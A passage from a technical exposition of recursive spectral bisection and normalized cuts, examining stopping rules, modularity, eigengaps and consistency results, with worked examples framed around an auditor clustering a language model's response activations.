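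Ncut depends heavily on how the weights were computed, yet the rule applies the same threshold τ to every branch and every graph. Couairon and colleagues raise each cosine similarity to a power, which shrinks weak links more than strong ones. On one set of street scenes, they compared their method with one that chose the number of segments from the eigenvalues. Their method did better for any τ between 0.35 and 0.67 when the power was 10, but only between 0.92 and 0.96 when the cosines were unaltered.

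The six-node example shows why the range moves. With link weights of 1 within groups and 0.5 between them, the Ncut is 0.86. Raising the weights to the tenth power leaves the 1s unchanged and turns 0.5 into about 0.001, so the Ncut falls to 0.003. With a ceiling of 0.5, the split would be rejected under the original weights and accepted under the new ones, even though the data and the groups are the same.

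### Rejecting smooth eigenvectors

A low Ncut doesn't show that the border has a definite position. Shi and Malik noticed that the values of some eigenvectors vary smoothly, and that many different thresholds along such a vector give similar Ncuts. To exclude these splits, they make a histogram of the values and compute

r = (count in the emptiest bin) / (count in the fullest bin)

If the values form two clumps, the bins between them are nearly empty and r is close to 0. Smoothly spread values fill all the bins, so r is higher. Shi and Malik set the limit at 0.06 in all their experiments and ignore eigenvectors whose r exceeds it.

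In a row of 1,000 nodes, each linked to its neighbours with weight 1, the Fiedler vector follows half a cosine wave. When its values are sorted into ten bins, each end bin holds about 205 nodes and each of the two middle bins about 64, so r is 0.31 and the check correctly rejects the split.

The limit can also reject real groups that overlap. If the fullest bin holds 3,000 responses and the valley between two groups holds 200, r is 0.067 and the split fails. Conversely, a single response with an extreme value can leave several bins empty, which makes r zero, so a smooth split passes. The result also depends on the number of bins.

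Shi and Malik also point out that stopping at a smooth eigenvector prevents the recursion from using later ones, which might separate groups perfectly. Suppose activations fill two long strips side by side, with a narrow gap between them. The Fiedler vector may vary smoothly along the length of the strips, so the recursion would stop before it reached the eigenvector that separates them.

In the 1997 version of their paper, Shi and Malik tested the border more directly. They moved the threshold slightly around its best position and divided the change in the cut by the total degree of the nodes that changed sides. In the six-node example with b = 0.1, moving one node of degree 2.3 across the border raises the cut from 0.9 to 2.6, so the ratio is 0.74. In the row, the cut is one link wherever the border falls, so the ratio is 0 and the split counts as unstable.

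### Modularity

A small cut may be unremarkable in a graph with few links. Newman, in *Finding community structure in networks using the eigenvectors of matrices*, argues that the weight between groups should be smaller than expected by chance. *Modularity* measures this by comparing the graph with a null model, a random graph in which each node keeps its expected degree but the links ignore any groups. In that model, the expected weight between nodes i and j is d(i)d(j)/V, where V is the total volume. Modularity is then

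Q = (1/V) Σ [w(i, j) − d(i)d(j)/V]

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs in the same group. Putting every node in one group gives Q = 0, and higher values mean more weight inside the groups than the null model predicts.

Schwartz and colleagues use modularity (Q) as a stopping rule in TooManyCells. The program splits a branch if the two parts have Q above 0. Otherwise it leaves the branch whole, because they consider the split no better than a random one.

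This turns out to be a ceiling on Ncut. Let s and t be the shares of the total volume in A and B, so that s + t = 1. The weight inside A is vol(A) − cut(A, B), counting each link from both ends, and likewise for B. The formula for Q becomes

Q = 1 − 2 cut(A, B)/V − s² − t² = 2st − 2 cut(A, B)/V

Since Ncut is cut(A, B)/(V × s × t), this equals

Q = 2st(1 − Ncut)

Q is therefore above 0 exactly when Ncut is below 1. Requiring a positive Q is the same as putting a ceiling on Ncut, except that the ceiling is not arbitrary, because the null model is the reason for setting it at 1.

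### Why random graphs score high

The reasoning behind Q > 0 holds for a split chosen without looking at the links. But the method searches for the best split, and a search through enough possibilities will find a good score by luck.

Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral, in *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks*, calculated how high modularity can be in random graphs where every pair of nodes has the same probability of a link, so there are no communities to find. With 200 nodes and a probability of 0.02, a typical graph can be divided into seven modules with about 36 links inside each, while a random division would give about 8. By their formula, the first division has a modularity of 0.49, compared with about 0 for the random one.

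Sparse graphs are the most vulnerable, and the auditor's graph is sparse, since linking each point to its 10 nearest neighbours gives an average degree between 10 and 20. For a random graph with 10,000 nodes and the same average degree, an approximate formula from Guimerà and colleagues gives a modularity between 0.21 and 0.34.

Graphs built from distances can score even higher, because a point's neighbours are usually close to one another. Guimerà and colleagues show that a row of S nodes can score about 1 − 2/√S. Cutting a row of 10,000 nodes into 100 equal pieces gives a score of about 0.98, close to the maximum of 1.

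They conclude that a network's modularity should always be compared with that of a random graph. *Partitioning and modularity of graphs with arbitrary degree distribution* extends the comparison to random graphs whose nodes have very unequal degrees. One of its estimates comes from recursive bipartitioning, which suits the auditor's method. But for activations, beating a random graph is too easy, since even points spread evenly over a strip, with no groups, would have higher modularity. Significance tests need a null model that keeps the geometry of the data and removes only the groups.

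### Comparing weights inside and between groups

Berg and colleagues combine three conditions. The first uses the ratio

R(A, B) = (average weight of pairs on the same side) / (average weight of pairs on opposite sides)

They continue splitting only if R is above a threshold, both sides meet a minimum size, and the split is stable across random seeds or time windows. They warn against reading much into a split with R near 1, because the weights are then almost uniform.

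In the six-node example R is 1/b, so it falls to 1 as the groups disappear. R works well for graphs like theirs, in which every pair has a link. In a sparse graph, most pairs on opposite sides have no link, and R can be very large even without a gap. For example, cutting the row of 1,000 nodes in the middle gives an R of 1,000. In their language-model test, splits that matched the described teams had an R of only about 1.09, so the useful threshold can also be very close to 1.

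The other two conditions also have drawbacks. A minimum size of 50 prevents the auditor's 40 strange responses from getting their own leaf. A stability requirement would reject the first cut dividing four groups at the corners of a square because that cut is unstable, even though it is harmless.

### A threshold in place of a count

The table shows the results of applying these rules to the row of 1,000 nodes, which has no groups, and to the six nodes with b = 0.5, which have two groups.

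| Split again if | Row of 1,000 nodes | Six nodes in two groups |
|---|---|---|
| Ncut is at most 0.04 | 32 pieces | No split |
| Ncut is at most 0.08 | 64 pieces | No split |
| Ncut is at most 0.5 | 256 pieces | No split |
| Modularity is above 0 | 488 pieces | The two groups |
| R is above 1.5 | Splits down to the minimum size | The two groups |
| Histogram ratio is below 0.06 (ten bins) | No split | Too few nodes for a histogram |

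No single ceiling on Ncut gives the right result for both graphs. A ceiling high enough to separate the two groups also cuts the row into hundreds of pieces, while one low enough to leave the row whole fails to separate the groups. The number of pieces in the row depends entirely on the ceiling.

A threshold has an advantage over a preset count because it lets the number of groups vary between datasets and between branches. Couairon and colleagues chose a threshold for this reason, since some photographs contain more objects than others. But someone still has to decide how fine the division should be.

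Schwartz and colleagues make that decision explicit in TooManyCells, which lets the user prune the finished tree by depth, branch size or modularity. With a strict modularity threshold, their tree of mouse spleen cells separated B cells, T cells, macrophages and dendritic cells. A looser threshold also separated two types of T cell and several types of B cell. Biologists already had names and marker genes for these types, so the researchers could tell that both levels were meaningful. The auditor looking for unknown behaviours has no known types to check the clusters against.

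### Choosing the number from the eigenvalues

The eigengap heuristic takes the number of groups from the whole graph at once. With the eigenvalues in increasing order, it picks

k = the position at which λ(k+1) − λ(k) is largest

The Laplacian of a graph in k separate pieces has exactly k eigenvalues equal to zero. Weak links between the pieces leave these eigenvalues close to zero, so a large jump after the k-th smallest eigenvalue suggests k groups.

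In the six-node example, the heuristic gives two groups if b is below 1/3 and otherwise gives one, meaning no split. At b = 0.5 it gives one group, while the modularity rule gives two. *Interpreting Economic Complexity* (2017) reports a one-group result for networks based on countries' exports, British regional industries and occupations in American states. In all three, the largest gap between consecutive eigenvalues came after the first, although the paper cautions that the heuristic usually works well only when clusters are pronounced.

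Von Luxburg illustrates the problem with points drawn from four bell-shaped groups. When the groups are well separated, a clear gap follows the fourth eigenvalue. As they overlap more, that gap shrinks until all the gaps are about the same size. *An Automated Spectral Clustering for Multi-scale Data* (2019) adds that the heuristic fails when groups differ in scale, as refusals and kinds of refusal would. For the row of 1,000 nodes, the gaps grow steadily towards the middle of the list, so the formula returns about 500 groups.

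Given k, *k-way spectral clustering* uses the first k eigenvectors together. Each point gets k coordinates, one from each eigenvector, and the k-means algorithm groups the points around k centres. *On Learning the Structure of Clusters in Graphs* (2022) proves a guarantee for this method that also strengthens the case for the eigengap heuristic. However, the guarantee assumes clusters of almost equal size, so it doesn't cover the auditor's 9,000 ordinary answers and 1,000 refusals.

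The k-way method has no early splits to get wrong, and it can use a later eigenvector even when the second one varies smoothly. However, it needs k in advance and returns a flat list of groups, and the groups for different values of k might not nest.

### Early mistakes stay in the tree

Once a split separates two responses, no later step can reunite them. Step 5 deletes the links between the two sides, and each side is then processed separately, without information about the other.

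Suppose three equal groups lie in a line, with weak links from the first to the second and from the second to the third. The Fiedler vector is positive on the first group, negative on the third and close to zero on the second. A cut at zero therefore divides the middle group according to tiny differences between its members. The next round separates each half of the middle group from the outer group beside it, and the tree ends with four leaves instead of three. The two halves of the middle group are in different main branches, which makes them look dissimilar.

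Searching for the threshold with the lowest Ncut usually prevents this error. If each group has an internal volume of 100 and each pair of neighbouring groups shares links of total weight 2, cutting off an end group gives an Ncut of 0.03, while cutting the middle group in half gives about 0.35. But a stopping rule with an Ncut ceiling of 0.5 would accept both cuts, so it wouldn't rule out the error if the threshold were wrong.

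Smaller mistakes can be more misleading. If the first cut leaves 30 ordinary answers among the refusals, those answers may be closer to one another than to anything else in that branch. A later split will then separate them into a small, compact group. The auditor could mistake this group for a rare behaviour, when its members actually belong to the largest group in the data.

Shi and Malik describe an alternative that can rejoin pieces that should not have been separated. It uses several eigenvectors to cut the graph into too many pieces, typically no more than 100, then repeatedly merges the two whose union gives the lowest total Ncut. However, the merging stops at a preset number of groups. The auditor can keep the tree and apply the same idea by saving the original W and using it to compare each leaf with leaves in other branches. This would reveal strong links between the 30 stray answers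 and the ordinary answers on the other side of the first cut.

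## What the method does to continuous variation

Recursive bisection with an Ncut ceiling of 0.5 cuts a row of 1,000 evenly spaced points into 256 pieces, even though the row has no gaps. The row is a good first example of continuous variation because every quantity in it has an exact formula. Rings, rectangles and bell-shaped clouds each add a complication.

### A line of points

Suppose the auditor's responses differ only in how formal they are, in even steps from the most casual to the most formal. The graph links each response to the next one up and the next one down, with weight 1. The two end points have degree 1 and all the others have degree 2. Write θ for π/(n − 1) and try the list

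x(i) = cos(π(i − 1)/(n − 1))

By the rule for adding cosines, x(i − 1) + x(i + 1) equals 2 cos(θ) x(i). For a point inside the line, the entry of (D − W)x is therefore 2x(i) − 2 cos(θ) x(i), which is the degree times (1 − cos θ) x(i). At the first point the entry is x(1) − x(2), or 1 − cos θ, so the same factor works there too. The list solves (D − W)x = λDx with

λ2 = 1 − cos(π/(n − 1))

The other solutions have two, three or more half-waves along the line and higher eigenvalues, so this list is the Fiedler vector. Its values fall from 1 at one end to −1 at the other and change sign in the middle.

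With 1,000 points, the cut falls between points 500 and 501, which are no further apart than any other neighbours. Its position depends on the ends of the line. If the auditor discards the 200 most casual responses, the cut moves by 100 places, and 100 responses switch sides even though the responses themselves are the same.

The cut also has an excellent score. Cutting after the k-th point removes one link and leaves volumes of 2k − 1 and 2n − 2k − 1, so

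Ncut = 1/(2k − 1) + 1/(2n − 2k − 1)

Perera and Mizoguchi (2012), in *Bipartition of graphs based on the normalized cut and spectral methods*, prove that the lowest Ncut of any split of a path graph with n points is 2/(n − 1) if n is even and 2(n − 1)/(n(n − 2)) if n is odd. For 1,000 points, this is about 0.002. Two groups of 500 responses, each response with degree 10, would have about the same Ncut if the links between the groups had a total weight of 5. In both graphs, about 0.1% of each side's link weight goes to the other side.

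Ncut can therefore be low either because few links cross the border or because each side is so long that an ordinary number of crossing links is small compared with its volume. In Shi and Malik's physical analogy, the nodes are masses and the links are springs. The eigenvectors are the patterns in which the system vibrates, with slower vibrations for lower eigenvalues. Two heavy lumps joined by a weak spring swing slowly against each other, and so do the two halves of a long chain of masses joined by identical springs.

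The position of the border hardly affects the Ncut. Cutting after point 400 instead of point 500 raises it by only 4%, and 997 of the 999 possible cuts fall below a ceiling of 0.5.

Each half is a shorter line, so the next round cuts it in the middle again. The best Ncut for a branch of m points is about 2/(m − 1), which rises as branches get shorter and first exceeds 0.5 when a branch is down to five points. Eight rounds of halving leave 232 leaves of four points and 24 leaves of three. If the auditor collected 2,000 responses over the same range of formality, there would be 512 leaves. The number of leaves here depends on the sample size, not on how many ways the model behaves.

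### Wider links

Most similarity graphs reach further than the nearest neighbour. If each point has links of weight 1 to the r nearest points on either side, r(r + 1)/2 links cross the middle, and the Ncut there is

Ncut = 2(r + 1)/(2n − r − 1)

Wider links raise the Ncut because the number of crossing links grows faster than the volume. The same 1,000 points then produce very different trees:

| Reach of the links, r | Ncut of the middle cut | Leaves with a ceiling of 0.04 | Leaves with a ceiling of 0.5 |
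|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.002 | 32 | 256 |
| 10 | 0.011 | 4 | 64 |
| 30 | 0.031 | 2 | 16 |
| 100 | 0.106 | 1 | 4 |

A border that stays in place when the weights change can still be arbitrary. The best cut of the evenly spaced line is in the same place for every r in the table, even though the line has no gap. Shi and Malik found the same stability in data with a true gap, 20 points scattered between 0 and 0.5 and 12 between 0.65 and 1. The normalized cut found the gap with all three of their weightings, which ranged from one that falls off steeply with distance to one that falls off slowly.

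### Two peaks where there is one group

It is natural to look at the Fiedler values themselves for signs of two groups, since two tight groups would give two clumps of values. Unfortunately the line gives two clumps as well. A cosine is steep in the middle of its fall and flat at the top and bottom, so neighbouring points differ by about 0.003 in the middle of the line and by only 0.000005 at the ends. Sorting the 1,000 values into ten bins of equal width gives these counts:

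205, 90, 74, 67, 64, 64, 67, 74, 90, 205

Each end bin of the Fiedler values holds about 20% of the points and each central bin about 6%. A statistical test can detect these two peaks, and a larger sample strengthens the result. But it would be wrong to conclude that the responses themselves form two groups, because the responses are evenly spaced. Measures of how well two groups fit the values have a similar problem, since splitting the Fiedler values at zero accounts for 81% of their variance, compared with 75% for splitting the original positions in the middle.

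Shi and Malik's histogram check does better. It rejects the split because the line's ratio of 0.31 is well above their limit. More bins lower the ratio, but for a long line it is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the number of bins, so it would take about 280 bins to get below the limit. A test for two peaks can also work if the auditor calibrates it on Fiedler values from data without groups.

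### A ring

Joining the two ends of the line makes a ring, which has no fixed middle. *Eigenvectors of graph Laplacians* (2023) gives the ring's eigenvectors, which come in pairs with equal eigenvalues. The second and third are a sine wave and a cosine wave that each go once around the ring. Any mixture of the two is also an eigenvector, and mixing them rotates the wave, so the method can cut the ring along any diameter.

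For a ring with an even number of points n, Perera and Mizoguchi give a lowest Ncut of 4/n. With 1,000 points, that is 0.004, and 500 different cuts achieve it. On a perfect ring, the choice among them depends on the software. In a real sample, small irregularities in the spacing determine which cut is lowest, so a new sample gives a different cut. If all cut directions are equally likely, the splits from two samples will disagree on an average of 25% of the ring, and at most 50%.

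When the data form a ring, the position of the first cut is arbitrary. Each half is then a line, which later rounds cut at its middle, so every border in the tree depends on that first cut. This could affect real activations, since language models represent some features, such as the days of the week, on rings. Repeating the method on fresh samples would show that the cut of a ring is arbitrary, because its position would change. It would not show this for a line, which is cut near the middle each time.

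### What happens with more data

More data would make the cut of the line more repeatable but no more meaningful. In *Consistency of spectral clustering*, von Luxburg, Belkin and Bousquet (2008) treat an eigenvector as a function that gives each sampled point a number. They prove that for the normalized Laplacian this function converges to a continuous function on the whole space the data come from, and that the split converges too. The proof requires independent samples, a continuous similarity that never reaches zero, and distinct eigenvalues, but it doesn't require the data to contain clusters. With Gaussian similarities, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of responses, so four times as many responses halve it.

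The condition that eigenvalues not be tied excludes the ring. When two eigenvalues are equal, the theory guarantees only that the set of mixtures of their eigenvectors converges, so the direction of the cut may keep changing no matter how large the sample gets.

The limiting function is continuous, so it can't jump from negative to positive. If the activations fill a connected region, the function must pass through zero somewhere inside it, and the cut there will separate responses with almost identical activations.

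García Trillos and Slepčev (2015), in *A variational approach to the consistency of spectral clustering*, let the links get shorter as the sample grows, which gives a simpler limit. If ρ is the density of the data, the limiting Fiedler function u minimizes

∫ |∇u|² ρ² dx / ∫ u² ρ² dx

among functions that balance, meaning that ∫ u ρ² dx is zero. Here |∇u| is the steepness of u. A steep change costs little where the density is low, so u tends to change quickly in sparse regions and stay flat in dense ones, which is why the method can find real gaps. If the density is the same everywhere, ρ cancels out and only the shape of the region matters. García Trillos and Slepčev point out that this uniform limit is the same for every kernel, the rule that turns distances into weights, within a broad class. Two kernels that agree on a split may simply be responding to the same shape.

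The theory requires a lot of data in high dimensions. With n responses in d dimensions, where d is at least three, links must be much longer than about (log n/n)^(1/d) times the size of the region, or the graph may become disconnected. For 10,000 responses, ignoring constant factors, that length is 0.1 times the size of the region in three dimensions and 0.5 times in ten, which is hardly local. The limit is therefore probably a good guide to activations only where they vary along a few directions.

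An arbitrary cut can also arise when the problem is solved exactly, without the eigenvector. García Trillos, Slepčev and colleagues (2014) prove a similar result in *Consistency of Cheeger and Ratio Graph Cuts* for exact solutions to two related problems, which divide the cut by the number of points on each side instead of their volume. If the underlying region has a single best balanced cut, the best cuts of the graphs converge to it. That cut minimizes the area of the border, weighted by the squared density along it and divided by a measure of balance.

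That formula shows how deep a dip in density must be for the border to fall there. In a uniform strip with one narrow dip, if balance is the product of the shares of points on the two sides, halving the strip gives 0.25 and cutting it a quarter of the way along gives 0.19. The border moves from the middle to a dip a quarter of the way along if the density there is below 87% of the density elsewhere. For a dip a tenth of the way along, the threshold is 60%. The method favours sparse regions, but it will also cut where the data is only slightly sparse, or not sparse at all.

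### A rectangle

Suppose that responses vary evenly in two ways at once, formality and length, and fill a rectangle with sides a and b. The limiting functions are products of cosines, and their eigenvalues are

π²(p²/a² + q²/b²)

where p and q count the half-waves along each side. If a is the longer side, the lowest non-zero eigenvalue has p = 1 and q = 0. The Fiedler function is then a single half-wave along the long side, and the cut goes straight across its middle. In a square the two directions tie, so the cut may be vertical, horizontal or diagonal.

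If responses evenly fill a rectangle that measures three units along formality and two along response length, the method first separates formal responses from casual ones. Each half measures 1.5 by 2, so response length is now the longer side, and the next round separates long responses from short ones. The result is four leaves: formal and long, formal and short, casual and long, and casual and short. The responses in each leaf fit its name, so an auditor reading samples could easily mistake the leaves for four distinct types of response, even though there are no gaps between them.

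### A bell-shaped cloud

Many measurements are densest near their average and thin out gradually. Spectral bisection cuts such a cloud through its densest part rather than leaving it whole or trimming its edges, even though the method is meant to avoid dense regions.

Nadler, Lafon and colleagues, in *Diffusion Maps, Spectral Clustering and Eigenfunctions of Fokker-Planck Operators*, write the density as e^(−U) and show that, with unlimited data and very short links, the eigenvectors approach solutions of

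Δψ − 2∇ψ · ∇U = −μψ

If a cloud is normally distributed, U is a sum of squares, and the solution with the smallest non-zero μ is the position along the cloud's longest axis, measured from the mean. This solution changes sign at the mean, so a cut at zero splits the cloud there.

The threshold with the lowest Ncut is also at the centre of the data. Moving the border out by 0.7 standard deviations along the longest axis reduces the weight of the crossing links by 39%, but it leaves only 16% of the volume on the smaller side, so the Ncut rises by 13%.

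With Gaussian similarities, the result doesn't depend on very short links. A random walker at position x along the axis moves, on average, to αx, where

α = s²/(s² + σ²)

The positions therefore solve the equation for the Fiedler vector exactly when data are unlimited, with λ2 = 1 − α. The chance of crossing the mean in one step is arccos(α)/π from either side, so

Ncut = (2/π) arccos(α)

This value is 0.09 if σ is a tenth of s and 0.41 if σ is half of s. Both are below the ceiling of 0.5, so they pass even though the cloud has only one peak.

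Shi and Malik's histogram check wrongly accepts a split through the most crowded part of the data in this case. The Fiedler values follow a bell curve, so the emptiest bins are in the tails. For 1,000 responses in ten bins, an end bin typically holds about 4 points and a central one about 240, a ratio of about 0.02, and the check accepts splits with a ratio below 0.06. A test for two peaks would usually reject this split, although it fails on the line.

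For data from two well-separated clouds, Nadler and colleagues describe a Fiedler function that is nearly constant within each cloud and changes sharply between them. A random walker spreads through one cloud quickly but takes a long time to leave it, whereas in a continuous shape those two times are similar. The ratio of the third eigenvalue to the second reflects this difference. It is about 4 for a long line, 2.25 for the 3-by-2 rectangle, at most 2 for a bell-shaped cloud and 1 for a ring, but 500 for two groups of three nodes joined by links of weight 0.001. A low ratio doesn't rule out groups, however, because three equally separated groups also have a ratio of 1.

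A narrow passage can also slow the walker down. Nadler and colleagues consider two large containers joined by a narrow tube, with points spread at the same density throughout. The Fiedler function is again nearly constant in each container and changes in the tube. Few points lie in the tube because it is narrow, so the containers still count as separate modes. *Diffusion Maps, Spectral Clustering and Reaction Coordinates of Dynamical Systems* (Nadler, Lafon and colleagues, 2008) separates the effects of density and shape by describing a different normalization whose eigenvectors depend only on the shape of the data. The auditor could run both versions. If a split disappears under the second normalization, it probably depended on a sparse region.

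### When continuous variation hides a real group

The method can also make arbitrary cuts before real ones. Suppose the auditor's 10,000 responses lie in a line, and the last 40 are a separate group, joined to the rest by one link of weight w while every other link weighs 1. Halving the line gives a normalized cut of about 0.0002. Separating the 40 gives about 0.013w, so that split comes first only if w is below about 0.016, which is more than 60 times weaker than an ordinary link.

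With w = 0.1, the method makes three arbitrary halvings, which shrink the part containing the group from 10,000 responses to 5,000, 2,500 and then 1,250, before it splits off the 40. The tree therefore shows a real border as a minor subdivision of one eighth of the data, three levels below an arbitrary one. Splits near the top are not always more trustworthy than those further down.

Nadler and colleagues found a similar effect in a dataset with one large cluster and two small ones. The second eigenvector separates the large cluster from the two small ones. The third describes variation inside the large cluster, even though there is a real gap between the small ones. Recursion helps here because the first cut puts the small clusters in their own branch.

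Using a few more eigenvectors may not always be enough to find the clusters. *Learning by Unsupervised Nonlinear Diffusion* (2018) discusses an example by Nadler and Galun with three bell-shaped clusters of different sizes and densities. Neither the second eigenvector alone nor the second, third and fourth together recover the clusters. The first eigenvector concentrated enough on the small clusters to reveal them is the sixth after the constant one.

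### The horseshoe effect

Plotting two eigenvectors against each other often reveals continuous variation that a tree hides. On the line, the third eigenvector is cos(2π(i − 1)/(n − 1)), which equals 2f² − 1, where f is the Fiedler value. Plotting the third eigenvector against f therefore gives a U, with the two ends of the line at the top and the middle at the bottom.

Such curves are common and are known as the horseshoe effect. Ecologists often find them when they compare sites by the species living there. In one Belgian survey, the order of the sites along the horseshoe closely followed altitude. The curve is easy to misread because the third eigenvector gives similar values to the two ends of the line, even though they differ most. Grouping points by that eigenvector alone would put the most casual and most formal responses together.

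Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008), in *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods*, explain where the horseshoe shape comes from. They take evenly spaced points on a line and replace each distance d with 1 − e^(−d), which shrinks the differences between large distances. They then apply multidimensional scaling, which draws a map from a table of distances. The main eigenvectors are approximately a sine and a cosine, and together they bend the line into a horseshoe. The bend comes from relying on distances between nearby points, which a similarity graph also does.

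Their data were votes in the United States House of Representatives in 2005. They compared 401 members by how often they disagreed across 669 roll calls, and found two horseshoes, one for each party. Their model of two separate lines predicts this pattern. One eigenvector separates the lines, and two more with equal eigenvalues order the points within each. The eigenvalues from the real votes were 0.132, 0.0076 and 0.0063, so the division between the parties was much stronger than anything inside them. (In this method the largest eigenvalues matter most, the reverse of the Laplacian.)

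Recursive bisection of these votes would probably separate the parties first and then split each party somewhere along its own curve. Both kinds of split would look the same in the tree, although only the split between the parties falls at a gap in the data.

Even the order of points along a horseshoe needs careful interpretation. Diaconis and colleagues compared it with ratings by Americans for Democratic Action, which scores members of Congress on 20 selected votes. The two orderings mostly agreed, but the Republicans Mary Bono and Gil Gutknecht ranked 248th and 373rd on the curve although both were rated 15%. Each had taken the liberal position on three of the 20 votes, with no overlap between their three.

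## When a tree is the right shape and when it is not

Some data are nested. For example, refusals might divide into curt and apologetic ones, and code might divide by programming language. According to several theorems, repeated bisection can recover nested groups like these under certain conditions. Those conditions also help predict which data will produce a misleading tree.

### Nested groups in a random graph

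*Consistency of Spectral Clustering on Hierarchical Stochastic Block Models* (Lei, Li and Lou, 2020) studies random graphs whose nodes belong to the leaves of a binary tree. The chance of a link between two nodes depends only on the smallest branch that contains both, and it rises with each step down the tree. In one example, the chance is 0.01 for two nodes that share only the root and 0.15 for two nodes in the same small group.

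Suppose the top split has n1 nodes on one side and n2 on the other. Let q be the chance of a link across the split, and let p1 and p2 be the lowest chances inside each side. The expected Laplacian D − W then has

λ2 = nq

λ3 = min(n1p1 + n2q, n2p2 + n1q)

and its Fiedler vector takes one positive value on one side and one negative value on the other. A cut at zero therefore finds the top split exactly, however unequal the sides and however many levels lie below.

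Any single random graph differs from this average. Lei and colleagues prove that the cut still places every node correctly, with high probability in large graphs, under two conditions:

min(n1(p1 − q), n2(p2 − q)) ≥ C√((n1p1 + n2p2) log n)

(dmin − nq)⁴ ≥ C dmax³ log n

Here dmin and dmax are the smallest and largest expected degrees, and C is a constant that the theorem doesn't specify. Every group must also hold at least a fixed share of the nodes. The left-hand side of the first condition is the eigengap λ3 − λ2, which usually depends on the smaller group. With 9,000 ordinary answers, 1,000 refusals, p1 = p2 = 0.01 and q = 0.001, the eigengap is 9, while the right-hand side is 30 times C. If the two groups were equal in size, the eigengap would be 45.

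After a perfect first cut, each side is a smaller graph of the same kind, so the theorem can apply again at the next level. Without the second condition, Lei and colleagues can still show that the share of misplaced nodes is small. But that weaker result doesn't extend to lower levels of the tree, because a branch with a few misplaced nodes no longer fits the model.

In simulations with 1,000 nodes in five groups of 200, the signs of the Fiedler vector matched the top split perfectly, even when link probabilities differed widely between levels. The method failed on a very sparse graph, where the vector had large values at a few nodes and was close to zero elsewhere.

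Lei and colleagues also tested seven real networks with known communities, using a score that equals 1 if the first cut splits no community. Six networks scored between 0.80 and 1. The seventh, a network of political blogs, scored 0.007, and using the normalized Laplacian raised this only to 0.012. They point to the network's uneven degrees, which range from 1 to 351. A nearest-neighbour graph of activations avoids very low degrees because every node has at least k links, but a few activations may be neighbours of very many others.

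A bigger difference is that the theorem assumes independent links, whereas in a similarity graph, two activations close to a third are probably close to each other. These results are therefore encouraging for the auditor but don't apply directly. Lei and colleagues also leave out stopping rules, so their theorem covers only where to cut.

### Trees with hidden branching points

Biologists face a similar problem when they reconstruct an evolutionary tree from living species, because the ancestors at the branching points are missing. *Spectral Top-Down Recovery of Latent Tree Models* (Aizenbud, Jaffe and colleagues, 2021) defines a similarity between species that multiplies along the path connecting them in the tree. If two species each have a similarity of 0.8 to their common ancestor, their similarity to each other is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.

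If the similarities between species are exact, splitting the species by the signs of the Fiedler vector always gives two groups that could be separated by removing one edge of the true tree. This holds for any binary tree and any edge strengths. The proof shows that eliminating the hidden nodes from a tree of the same shape leaves the Laplacian of the similarity graph, then uses an earlier theorem about the Fiedler vectors of such graphs.

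The first cut can fall on any edge of the tree, so it need not match the oldest division. If species branch off one at a time along a long trunk, the first cut may well fall partway along the trunk.

When the similarities are estimated, the guarantee needs much more data. For m species whose similarities also form nested blocks, the required length of the genetic sequences grows roughly as m² log m, and faster if some species are very dissimilar. This requirement is probably pessimistic, since sequences of 8,000 letters were enough for useful results in a simulation with 2,000 species, where m² is 4 million. A standard program took over five and a half hours to build the tree. Splitting the species spectrally first, into groups of at most 128, cut this to about 21 minutes with similar accuracy.

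### A guarantee for any graph

Kannan, Vempala and Vetta, in *On Clusterings*, assume no model at all. They call a division of a graph an (α, ε)-clustering if every cut inside a cluster has a Cheeger cut of at least α, and links between clusters hold at most a fraction ε of the total weight. Good clusters have a high α and a low ε. If such a clustering exists, recursive spectral bisection finds one with

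α′ = α² / (72 log²(n/ε))

ε′ = 20√ε log(n/ε)

without knowing the number of clusters. Their version keeps each node's original degree after a cut by replacing the lost links with a link from the node to itself.

The guarantee is too loose to help the auditor. With n = 10,000, α = 0.5 and ε = 0.01, the formula for ε′ gives more than 20, but a fraction of the weight can't exceed 1. The formula gives less than 1 only when ε is at most a few millionths. An (α, ε)-clustering also doesn't require gaps between clusters. For example, cutting a row of 1,000 nodes into ten equal pieces gives α = 0.01 and ε = 0.009. Real groups would have an α much larger than ε.

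Kwok, Lau and colleagues, in *Improved Cheeger's Inequality*, give a better bound for a single cut. The spectral method finds a cut whose Cheeger value is at most a constant times kλ2/√λk, for any k of 2 or more. If the graph has two tight groups, λ3 is large, so the spectral cut is within a constant factor of the best possible. Bisection is therefore most reliable when the graph has exactly one good split.

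### Word statistics shaped like a tree

Language itself could give activations a nested structure. An owl is a bird and a bird is an animal, and words that are close in this hierarchy tend to appear near each other in text. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, work out what follows. They measure how often words i and j occur together, compared with chance, by

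M(i, j) = (P(i, j) − P(i)P(j)) / (½(P(i, j) + P(i)P(j)))

where P(i, j) is the probability of finding the pair together and P(i) and P(j) are the probabilities of the single words. Simple word embeddings, which assign each word a vector, are built from the leading eigenvectors of this matrix.

The theorem assumes that M depends only on the number of steps between two words in the hierarchy, that it is positive and falls with every step, and that the hierarchy is a regular tree in which every word above the bottom level has two words below it. The first eigenvector then varies only with a word's level. Among those that separate branches, the leading eigenvector for a taller branch has an eigenvalue at least as large as that for a shorter one. Broad distinctions such as plant and animal therefore come before finer ones such as bird and fish. (Large eigenvalues come first here, the reverse of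 the Laplacian.)

The proof relies on the tree's symmetry. Swapping the two branches below any word leaves all distances unchanged, so each eigenvector can be chosen to contrast the two sides of a single branching point. The matrix for a shorter branch is also a corner of the matrix for a taller one, and a corner of a symmetric matrix can't have a larger top eigenvalue than the full matrix.

Nava and Wyart tested the prediction on trees of 15 words from WordNet, a database of word meanings, with up to 5,000 trees for each starting word. They compared the leading eigenvectors that the theory predicts with those of real word vectors. Embeddings built from Wikipedia matched the predictions much better than shuffled words did, and so did the output vectors of Gemma 2B, which the model uses to score each possible next token.

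The match was much weaker for activations from the middle layers of Gemma 2B and Llama-3.2-1B, though still better than chance. These activations are the closest to the auditor's data, but they come from single words rather than whole responses. Nava and Wyart also chose words that already formed a tree, so their test doesn't show that bisection would find a tree in mixed data. Since word statistics alone can produce this geometry, a tree of topics in the auditor's data needn't reflect any separate mechanism in the network.

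### Three groups at equal distances

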